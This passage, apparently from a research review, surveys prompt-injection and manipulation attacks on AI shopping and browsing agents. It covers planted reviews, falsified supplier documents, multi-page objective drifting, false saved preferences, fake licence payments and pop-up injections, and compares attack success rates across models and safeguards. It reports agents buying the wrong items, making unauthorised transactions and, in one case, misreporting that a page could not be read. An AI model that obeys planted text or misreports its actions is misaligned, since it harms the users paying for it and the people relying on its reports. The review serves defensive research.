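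The wording of the user's request matters for a similar reason. In another test of a product-switching attack, the full request allowed the agent to buy with the user's saved details and gave a reason to hurry. The attack succeeded in 77.78% of runs with this request, 65.97% without the permission to buy, and 61.11% without the reason to hurry. But the agents also became less useful, disrupting the task in 22.22% of runs without the permission and 29.86% without the reason to hurry, up from 11.11% with the full request.

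Businesses that use language models to process suppliers' documents face a related problem. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on six kinds of industrial paperwork, including procurement, where the model turned a supplier's quote into a structured record. Of the 3,000 attacks across all six tasks, 65.1% succeeded. In procurement the rate was 62.8%, and attacks that told the model to replace a true fact with a false one succeeded 74% of the time.

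These falsification attacks were the most successful kind in every task. They worked in 45% of trials on one Claude Sonnet model that resisted nearly everything else. Payloads that told this model to ignore its instructions never succeeded, and the success rate across all attacks was 10.7%. The paper calls the model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in another. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a figure looks like normal document work, so it is less likely to seem suspicious. In one procurement run, however, Claude detected an instruction to change the quoted price to one cent, kept the true total of $11,040, and warned the reader.

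The procurement figure does not estimate how often a purchasing agent would place a bad order, because the models only produced records and bought nothing. Three of the five were small open models, and attacks on them succeeded 84% to 90% of the time, which raises the average. The average also includes attacks added directly to the prompt, which succeeded 73.2% of the time across all six tasks, compared with 57.0% for payloads hidden in the document. The researchers detected success by searching the output for known markers, so a model that quotes a marker while warning about it may count as compromised. Still, a false price or specification in a procurement record could mislead whoever later chooses the supplier, even if that person never sees the original document.

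### Ratings and pictures around a payload

Some models check a review against the other information the agent sees. Wang and colleagues planted a review that told the agent to cancel a purchase, and varied only its star rating. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 55.56% of runs when a low rating matched the review's complaint and in 19.44% when a high rating contradicted it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86.11% of runs with either rating.

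Checking whether a review's star rating fits its text offers shoppers little protection, because an attacker who writes a hostile review also chooses its rating and can make the two match.

A separate experiment changed a product's image but not its text. BrowserUse with GPT-5 had to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi, with 30 runs in each condition. On the clean page, it chose the 15-pack in 10% of runs and the 12-pack in 70%. After the researchers added false bestseller badges and similar claims to the 15-pack's image, it chose the 15-pack in 76.67% of runs and the 12-pack in 20%. The altered image imitated a mark that shops award and contained no command, so it worked more like the forged page data in the previous section than like a planted instruction.

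When the page also showed a low rating for the 15-pack, the agent chose it in 23.33% of runs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that ratings weaken the picture's effect without removing it. But the difference between this and the original 10% is seven runs versus three, which could easily be chance. The strong effect without ratings is much harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from one product family and one agent.

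### How far into the task the payload sits

Wang and colleagues varied how far from the payload BrowserUse started in a product-switching attack. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started at the shop's homepage and 97.2% of runs that started directly at the payload. Judging from the logs, the difference seems to come mostly from agents that failed before reaching the payload, rather than from any greater readiness to obey it.

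Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, studied the same question with 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report. Each task had a planned sequence of three software tools. In separate runs, Rashidi attached a payload to the output of the first tool, the second, and so on, and counted an attack as successful if the agent took the attacker's action.

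With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the ASR was 60% when the payload was at the first tool, 20% at the second and 10% at the third. With the payload at the second tool, 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent reached it, often because the agent already had its answer. The ASR was 0% at the fourth and fifth positions, but these were outside the planned sequence and agents rarely got that far. Changing the maximum number of steps had no clear effect. The ASR at the first tool was 60% with a limit of three or five steps and 65% with a limit of seven.

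Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every position, but this is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. With 20 runs per position, the 95% confidence interval extends to 16.1%. At the first tool, Haiku used no tools in nine of the 20 runs and so never read the payload in those runs. It resisted in the other 11, but that is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 26%. A shopping agent has to open pages to do its job, so the nine runs without a tool call don't show how Haiku would respond to a hostile review.

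On a shopping site, the equivalent of the first tool is often the list of search results, so a payload in a product title may succeed more often than one in a review. This is an inference from office tasks, but the homepage experiment also found that fewer attacks succeed when an agent has further to go.

### Influence spread over several pages

A long shopping trip can also give the attacker more chances. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that build up over many steps. One of them, objective drifting, targets an agent told to keep costs down while it shops in a simulated store. The attacker plants both persuasion and orders in search results and product descriptions, in passages that promote quality or a brand over price. Many of these passages look harmless on their own. Others pose as a clarification of the user's wishes or as a company purchasing rule, and the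 bluntest openly reverse the instruction to save money.

In the paper's example, the user wanted a quick-drying men's T-shirt in a particular colour and a very large size for less than $70. On clean pages, the agent bought one for $13.71. The researchers then planted three passages in the search results and four on a product page. The agent ran the same search, saw the cheap shirts again and bought a "Pro" version for $49.99, so the attack cost the user an extra $36.28.

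The attack success rate for objective drifting was 5.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 73.7% with GPT-5.1, all from late 2025. The rate was 92.2% with Qwen-3, an open model.

These figures don't show how much the spreading itself contributed, and one well-placed passage might have produced much of the effect in the shopping test. Jiang and colleagues compared a single payload with a multi-step attack only for a different kind of attack, in which the agent carries out an extra task such as sending an email. The multi-step version raised the ASR from 2.08% to 21.5% with GPT-5.1 but left it at 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The multi-step attacker could also rewrite its text after a failure, so the increase may not come from the extra steps alone.

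Changing the framework to repeat the user's request at each step reduced objective drifting, lowering the ASR with GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 31.0%. This may be because the request loses influence as page text accumulates, and repeating it restores some of it.

Some frameworks store facts about the user and retrieve them in later sessions, so an attack can last beyond a single shopping trip. AgentLAB includes attacks in which hidden text, for example in an email or a product description, is saved as a false user preference. The agent later retrieves this preference and does something it would normally refuse to do. These attacks succeeded in 38.8% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, far above the same models' rates for objective drifting. The harmful tasks came from a general safety benchmark rather than a shop, but a shopping agent that saves preferences from what it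 reads could be vulnerable to the same attack.

### How firmly each effect is established

Most of the direct evidence about shops comes from StakeBench, which has several limits. It runs each case three times, which is enough to compare whole agents but not to measure one template precisely. With 36 runs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, and more if runs with the same product tend to end alike. A GPT-5 judge labelled every run, including those of agents that used GPT-5. Human reviewers checked half of the runs and agreed with the judge on attack success in 90.66% of them. The agents had no added defences, which might have made the attacks less successful. The researchers also did not tailor the payloads to the two models under attack, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often.

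The effect of similarity between the attacker's goal and the user's has the broadest support. It changed the success rate by 40 to 51 points in two frameworks, and the falsification results for product documents fit the same explanation. In Rashidi's office tests, attacks on file tasks often worked when they asked the agent to forward a document it was already handling, but attempts to add a secret recipient to a thank-you email never worked. These tests also support the explanation, but they don't prove it because Rashidi did not vary similarity separately. An effect from giving the agent more freedom is plausible for the same reason, but the evidence for it comes from only one attack template.

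The framework clearly matters for at least some models. Attacks succeeded 126 times in Nanobrowser and four times in BrowserUse, and judge errors would have to be very lopsided to produce that gap. However, two frameworks are too few to show which design is safer in general. The evidence on payload position is also good, but only as evidence of how often agents reach a payload.

The other effects need to be replicated before a developer relies on them. The rating result comes from one planted review, and only one of the two models responded to the contradiction. The picture result comes from three packs of the same drink. For influence spread over several pages, a simple experiment is still missing. It would compare what the agent buys when a text is on one page of a shop with what it buys when the same text is divided among several pages.

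## Do more capable models resist better when they shop?

When several models face the same attack, the least capable usually resist worst, but neither capability nor price reliably predicts the order of the rest. In StakeBench, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted better than the more expensive GPT-5 when the attacker wanted to sell a rival product. Newer models mostly resist better than older ones, though one upgrade made an agent much easier to hijack on shopping pages.

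### A simulated restaurant market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, released by Microsoft in October 2025, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The agent searches a list of restaurants, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. A second version has building contractors instead of restaurants.

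To test manipulation, the researchers varied the description that a business shows to customers' agents.

| Condition | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Control | Honest advertising |
| Authority | Invented awards and certificates |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Loss aversion | Warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants |
| Basic injection | A fake system instruction to choose this business every time |
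| Strong injection | A fake emergency alert that accused rivals of disease and fraud and told agents not to contact them |

They measured how many payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible three, and averaged the results over five runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant, typically sending the manipulating business less than one of the three payments. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent it all three when its description contained an injection. False advertising also increased its payments from these models, and made-up claims about awards and popularity worked particularly well on the two open ones.

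Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to strong injection in the restaurant market, where Bansal and colleagues report a mean payment "dropping to 1.6". This is probably what the honest restaurants received, since they had been getting most of the money. If so, the attacker took up to 1.4 of the three payments.

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, paid almost nobody. Its main failures included stopping before paying and criticising its own wrong actions while still carrying them out. A tester who looked only at the attacker's income would rate it as highly resistant, even though it could hardly shop.

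Accounts of the experiment disagree about which Claude model resisted every manipulation attempt. Microsoft's blog post, *Magentic Marketplace*, names Sonnet 4 in the text but Sonnet 4.5 in the chart, and the paper's section on manipulation names Sonnet 4.5. A chart caption in the post also describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contradicts the paper. That chart's description lists GPT-4o, not GPT-4.1, so the caption may have confused the two.

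Bansal and colleagues see a divide by size and capability, and Microsoft researchers later listed GPT-4o among the "smaller models". But GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model in 2024 and is about a year older than GPT-4.1, so its failure could reflect its age as easily as its tier. The two open models are better evidence that size matters, because they came out in the summer of 2025 and still failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash is in a cheap tier but mostly resisted, so a low price alone doesn't explain the failures. No two models in the experiment differ in only one of these respects.

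Models that resisted injection could also be careless shoppers. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 was among the most biased. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by planting an instruction. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, but by only 4.3% with GPT-4o, one of the easiest models to hijack.

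### Haggling over coffee beans

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a 2026 follow-up, Huang, Payne and colleagues reduced the market to one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Both gain at any price in between, and the seller makes a loss below $4. They have five turns to agree.

The researchers had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiating ploys. In one, based on an article about the mathematics of neural networks, the buyer claims that its payment software cannot go above a certain price. In another, based on an article that mentioned rising seas, the buyer offers to rescue the stranded seller. GPT-5 used the ploys as the buyer, and the models under test played the seller.

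Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played both sides without ploys, none of 1,000 rounds ended in a loss, so the ploys almost certainly caused the losses.

The gap between Qwen3-4B and the other two models is very large, which is consistent with the restaurant experiment. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5 is three deals in a thousand, too small to rank them with confidence, and it is no evidence that the more expensive model bargained more safely.

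These rates leave out bad deals that don't count as losses, such as accepting $4.10 a bean when the seller could have got $6. The models were also tested as sellers, whereas a shopping agent buys.

Inventing a price limit is manipulation in bargaining rather than prompt injection in the strict sense. A seller's agent is supposed to take the buyer's messages into account, and a buyer that invents a limit is lying about its own position without claiming the authority of the seller's owner. A defence that looks for planted instructions would probably miss the lie.

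### Scam sites and 26 models

The security company Zscaler tested models on malicious websites it had found on the live web. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one site that posed as documentation for programming software. The attacker used hidden text and metadata to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and the site accepted cards and cryptocurrency. The attacker had also filled the site with search terms so that agents looking for the software would find it.

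Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it simulated funds with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid:

- Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (Meta, 2024)
- Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct (Meta, 2024)
- Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025)
- Gemini 3 Flash (Google, 2025)

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in Google's top tier when it was released, but that didn't protect it. Gemini 3 Flash wasn't protected either, although it is a generation newer. The two Llama models are both old and open, so the test can't show whether age or openness mattered.

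The other 22 models may be less safe than they look, because Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each one. If it ran each model once, a model that pays on one visit in ten would have had a 90% chance of passing.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text that presented it as the official address. Here the agent had no payment tool and only had to judge which sites to trust. No model accepted the fake when it could also see the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Neither was among the four models that had paid for the fake licence, so a ranking based on either site would have missed every failure on the other.

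The agent in the payment test was a coding assistant, so buying a software licence looked like part of its job, just as buying a rival charger looks like part of a shopping agent's. Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, told SC Media he suspected the attackers asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual spending limits. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the licence price, so they don't show that any agent had paid for it.

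### Twelve consumer assistants and a fake review page

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a test of twelve finished consumer products on 10 and 11 June 2026, with their default settings and whatever safeguards the companies had added. The testers published a review page for a fictional pair of earbuds, with a hidden instruction telling AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and end their answers with a code. They gave each assistant the address of its own copy of the page and asked what to know before buying. They used the server log to see which assistants had opened the page and the code to see which had obeyed.

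Nine assistants opened the page. Only Mistral's obeyed the hidden instruction, adding the praise and the code to a summary that had just reported battery problems. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the instruction.

Three of the twelve assistants (ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI) never opened the page, so the attack succeeded against one of the nine that did. Copilot and Meta AI still answered the question, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name.

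The page also contained a visible, unsupported claim that the battery failed after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four (Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE) repeated this false claim as fact, and the other four said it was unverified. The hidden instruction controlled one assistant, so a seller who wanted to damage a competitor would have done better with the false claim.

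The ninth assistant, Perplexity, told the user it couldn't retrieve the page, although the log showed it had. Its suggested follow-up questions repeated the battery claim. A tester without the log would have wrongly grouped Perplexity with ChatGPT.

The testers ran each assistant once, except Perplexity, which they ran twice. They deliberately chose an obvious instruction, so a subtler one might have fooled more assistants. The tests didn't include any purchases. The testers reported each assistant's product name but not the model behind it, so the results can't be used to compare tiers.

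### A newer Claude that did worse on Amazon pages

An upgrade within one tier can make an agent less safe. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built imitation pages for *VPI-Bench* from screenshots of real sites, including Amazon. While doing a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest glasses, the agent encountered a pop-up advertisement with instructions to do something else, such as send out a private file. The attacks were designed to cause theft and damage, so their success rates don't measure wrong purchases.

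Two of the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Both used Anthropic's computer-use framework, which lets a model control a whole computer and includes some of Anthropic's safeguards. The table shows how often the agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

| Imitation site | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
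| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| BBC News | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% |

The Amazon figures match 8 and 57 successes in 180 runs, a gap too large to be explained by chance. On the Booking.com pages, the older model recognised the pop-up as an attack in 64.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for its successor.

The newer model did worse on all three sites where the payload was a pop-up. It did slightly better when the payload was in an email or chat message, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The upgrade seems to have made the agent more vulnerable to pop-ups, but not to attacks in general.

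Cao and colleagues also ran six models in Browser Use, an open-source framework without Anthropic's safeguards. On the Amazon pages, all six started the attacker's task in every run. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each finished it in 96.5% of runs, GPT-4o in 87.7%, DeepSeek-V3 in 79.0% and Llama 4 Maverick in 73.7%. The lower rates reflect failure to complete the task rather than resistance to the attack.

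Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's task in 100% of runs in Browser Use, compared with 31.7% in Anthropic's framework. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's safeguards for the lower rate. However, only one of the frameworks gave the agent access to the user's files, so the two were tested against different attacks. Some of the difference in rates may come from the attacks.

In the email tests, the user's task affected the attempt rate more than the choice of model did. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails and in 16.67% when the user asked for summaries. Across all eight agents, attempt rates on the email pages ranged from 38.5% to 56.7%.

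### What the developers publish

All the models in *VPI-Bench* are more than a year old. For newer models, most of the numbers come from their developers, who choose the attacks, the safeguards and how to count the results.

Anthropic compared model tiers by testing four of its 2025 models in a browser against an adaptive attacker that could make 100 attempts in each test environment. It calculated the attack success rate using only the attacks that the model encountered.

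| Model | Model only | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Opus, the most expensive tier, had the lowest attack success rate in every column. But without safeguards, Haiku did slightly better than the more expensive Sonnet 4.5, which did no better than Sonnet 4. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Chance could explain the 1.8-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, particularly if attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. The four-point gap between Haiku and Opus is less likely to be due to chance.

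In this browser agent, the improved safeguards mattered more than the model tier. Haiku, the cheaper model, let through 2.4% of attacks with these safeguards, while Opus let through 8.0% without any.

A low success rate per attempt can still leave an agent exposed to an attacker who keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tests. The company's strongest attacks broke through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be over 99%, so the model must have resisted much better in some scenarios than in others. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

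Results for one model also vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A shopping agent that uses a graphical interface more closely resembles the second setting.

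Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The result applies to Anthropic's own software with a setting called Auto Mode switched on, so it describes the protected product rather than the model alone. With 129 scenarios, the true failure rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 3%, and this estimate doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

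In Gray Swan's general test, prompt injection attacks had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 (May 2026). The rates for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (both June 2026), were 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in resisting prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety.

OpenAI's latest results show a similar improvement. In August 2026, the company added injection results to its safety document for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then reported that the company's flagship model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which cut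 the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Those figures come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker, and OpenAI also trained Astra against an attacker of this kind. Gray Swan's test, which is more independent, used 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and software tools. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on.

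Gray Swan's attacks must have been harder for Astra than OpenAI's own, because the number of attempts doesn't explain why Astra did so much worse in Gray Swan's test. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, 15 attempts would succeed at least once in at most about 3.1% of scenarios (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). The result matters to shoppers because Astra powers OpenAI's "dots", the agents that can pay through ChatGPT Wallet.

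A related test gives some evidence about OpenAI's smaller models. An agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board, where planted posts urged it to reveal private information or approve improper access. OpenAI treats this as a test of communication between agents, but the posts work much like indirect injections. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol took the unauthorised action in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna in none. Luna scored lowest of the three GPT-6 models on OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, yet it resisted as well as Astra, the flagship, and better than GPT-6 Sol.

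OpenAI also measured how often agents made transactions that the user hadn't authorised. The difficulty in this test came from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not from attacks. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.

| Model (all 2026) | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
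| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 range, made the most unauthorised transactions in both columns. The policy reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 31.2 points to 3.1. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates are much higher than in everyday use.

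Google has published much less. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the large developers' safety documents and found no injection results for Gemini 3 models. Anthropic had published rates for four settings, most of them broken down by number of attempts, and OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks. Most of what is known about Gemini's resistance therefore comes from outsiders such as Zscaler and Microsoft, and none of their tests covers Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the model behind Google's free shopping agent.

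### The results side by side

| Test | Models | Attack and safeguards | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 (2025) | Fake instruction in a business description | Payments to the attacker, out of three | Typically under 1 |
| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024), GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B (2025) | Same | Same | Often 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash / GPT-5 / Qwen3-4B (2025) | Bargaining ploys, not injection | Negotiations that ended in a loss | 0.2% / 0.5% / 17.1% |
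| Zscaler | 26 models (2024 to 2026) | Hidden request for $3, no spending limit | Models that paid, number of runs not stated | 4 of 26 |
| Search Engine World | Consumer assistants (June 2026) | Hidden instruction to praise a product, normal product safeguards | Assistants that opened the page, nearly all with one run | 1 of 9 |
| Cao and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) / Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Pop-up on an imitation Amazon page, Anthropic's safeguards of the time | Runs | 4.4% / 31.7% |
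| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) / GPT-5 (2025) | Pop-up on an imitation Amazon page, no added safeguards | Runs | 87.7% / 96.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 / Sonnet 4.5 / Opus 4.5 (2025) | Adaptive attacker in a browser, no safeguards | Attacks the model encountered | 12.0% / 13.8% / 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Same | Same attacker, improved safeguards | Same | 2.4% / 1.9% / 1.4% |
| Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.8 / Opus 5 (2026) | Attacks in several settings | At least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% / 2.0% |
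| Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol / GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 1,810 attacks in several settings, safeguards on for Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% / 8.5% |

Figures can be compared within a row, between the two rows from Bansal and colleagues, and between the two from Anthropic. The Anthropic rows are the best evidence on tier because they compare three tiers of model, from the same developer and the same autumn, against the same attacker. The first row from Cao and colleagues similarly compares models with different release dates within a single tier.

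The two Gray Swan rows are weak evidence for choosing one model over the other. Both give the rate of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra suggest that Opus 5 is harder to hijack. But each developer published its own result, and the selection of attacks and the safeguards may have differed.

No other rows are comparable, even when they contain the same model. For example, GPT-5 made a loss in 0.5% of negotiations over coffee beans but completed the attacker's task in 96.5% of runs on the imitation Amazon pages.

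## Why does robustness not simply rise with capability or price?

As language models become more capable, they get better at following instructions, including those an attacker has planted. They also get better at recognizing that a sentence in a product review did not come from the user, which helps protect the shopper. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the developer trained the model, and a model's size and price are poor guides to that training.

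### Two opposed effects

A payload succeeds only if the model is able to carry it out and then obeys it. If *c* is the share of payloads a model is able to carry out, and *o* is the share of those that it obeys, then

ASR = *c* × *o*.

More capability usually raises *c*. It may also lower *o*, because a model that reads better is more likely to identify who wrote an instruction, but this is not guaranteed. Invented figures for three models show what can happen.

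| Model | Able to carry out the payload | Obeys when able | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Medium | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Large | 99% | 25% | 25% |

ASR rises from the small model to the medium one, then falls with the large one, so comparing only two of the models can mislead testers about how capability affects safety. The small and large models have almost the same ASR, but for different reasons. An attacker could raise the small model's ASR by simplifying the payload, but this would barely help against the large model. To tell these cases apart, testers need to know how well each model completes ordinary shopping tasks when nobody is attacking it.

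A model can also obey a command that it internally represents as only data. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same commands in two roles, as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to tell the two roles apart. Given one example of each role, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. Yet in a separate test, Qwen-2.5-7B obeyed 47.0% of payloads.

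The researchers also edited Qwen's internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data. Edits at layers 8 to 16 of the model's 28 never changed which tool it chose, while edits at layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of choices. The distinction was therefore readable inside the model before it had much influence on the choice. This suggests that a model needs to learn to act on the distinction as well as detect it, although the edits don't show how an unedited model decides.

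### Training can decide which effect wins

Ordinary instruction training rewards a model for following the instructions in its input. Most of those instructions come from the user, so a model can score well without learning to check who wrote them. Training against injection adds examples in which a document or web page contains a command, and rewards the model for sticking to the user's request. A capable model can then use its reading ability to distinguish the user's request from the embedded command.

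*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Llama models from 2024, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and one with 70 billion. It compared them with Meta-SecAlign, versions of the models trained to resist injection, on the same 400 combinations of task and attack.

| Model size | ASR without the training | ASR with the training |
|---|---|---|
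| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one without the training and slightly better with it. Chance could explain either difference, but not the effect of the training, which cut the ASR by 55% in the small model and 74% in the large one. Nguyen and colleagues give no task-completion rates for the trained models, so some of the drop in ASR could come from the models becoming less capable.

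### The first evidence that larger models obey more

The idea that larger models might be easier to hijack goes back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning entries, including a prompt injection task with 1,000 examples. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them. After several ordinary examples, it received a sentence containing a command, which it was supposed to repeat or capitalise like the others.

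On this task, the contest measured loss instead of counting successful attacks. Loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation, so it is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 2.30 when *p* is 10%. Loss can rise because a model gives more probability to a wrong continuation that it already rated most likely, so the results can't be converted into an attack success rate.

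The smallest models had a high loss. Loss fell as models grew, up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, then rose again in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues call this an inverted U, because performance first improves and then declines. They explain that the smallest models couldn't copy a sentence, medium-sized ones learned to copy the pattern, and the largest began to follow the planted command. The highest losses among large models came from two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had tuned to be helpful or to follow instructions.

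A year later, *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) found that the trend could reverse. The researchers asked models to translate up to 817 questions between English and four other languages. In the attacked version, each question began with an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark.

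Under attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translated English into German and French most reliably at the second or third of four sizes, and much less reliably at the largest. But two later OpenAI models of the largest size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, resisted better. Llama 2's chat models from 2023 got worse and then better as size increased. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on computer code, instruction tuning or both could explain the improvement.

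Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT also had it and still got worse with size. The two most heavily affected series in the contest had similar tuning. The content of the training probably matters more than whether a model had any, although neither study varied that content directly.

The translation study also shows that failure at a task can be mistaken for resistance to prompt injection. Without an example translation, the basic Llama 2 models often repeated the English question instead of translating it. The scoring counted these outputs as successes because they ended with a question mark. Sun and Miceli-Barone found the problem by reading the outputs and discounted those results.

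### Larger models and the choice between documents

Some search systems use a language model to decide which documents best answer a query, much as a shopping agent chooses between listed products. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2025 experiment on such systems. They first recorded which document a model chose when all the text was clean. They then planted a payload in a document it had rejected and counted the attack as successful if the model switched to that document.

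One type of payload was a command to choose the document, and another redefined relevance. The table shows results for 2025 models with the second type placed at the end of the document. Ranking quality is a standard score from 0 to 1, measured without any attack. An ordinary keyword search scored 0.51.

| Model (parameters) | Clean ranking quality | ASR, choice of two | ASR, choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|
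| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 0.23 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.67 | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.72 | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.72 | 71.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 0.55 | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.62 | 3.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 8.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 0.75 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 0.72 | 95.4% | 96.3% |

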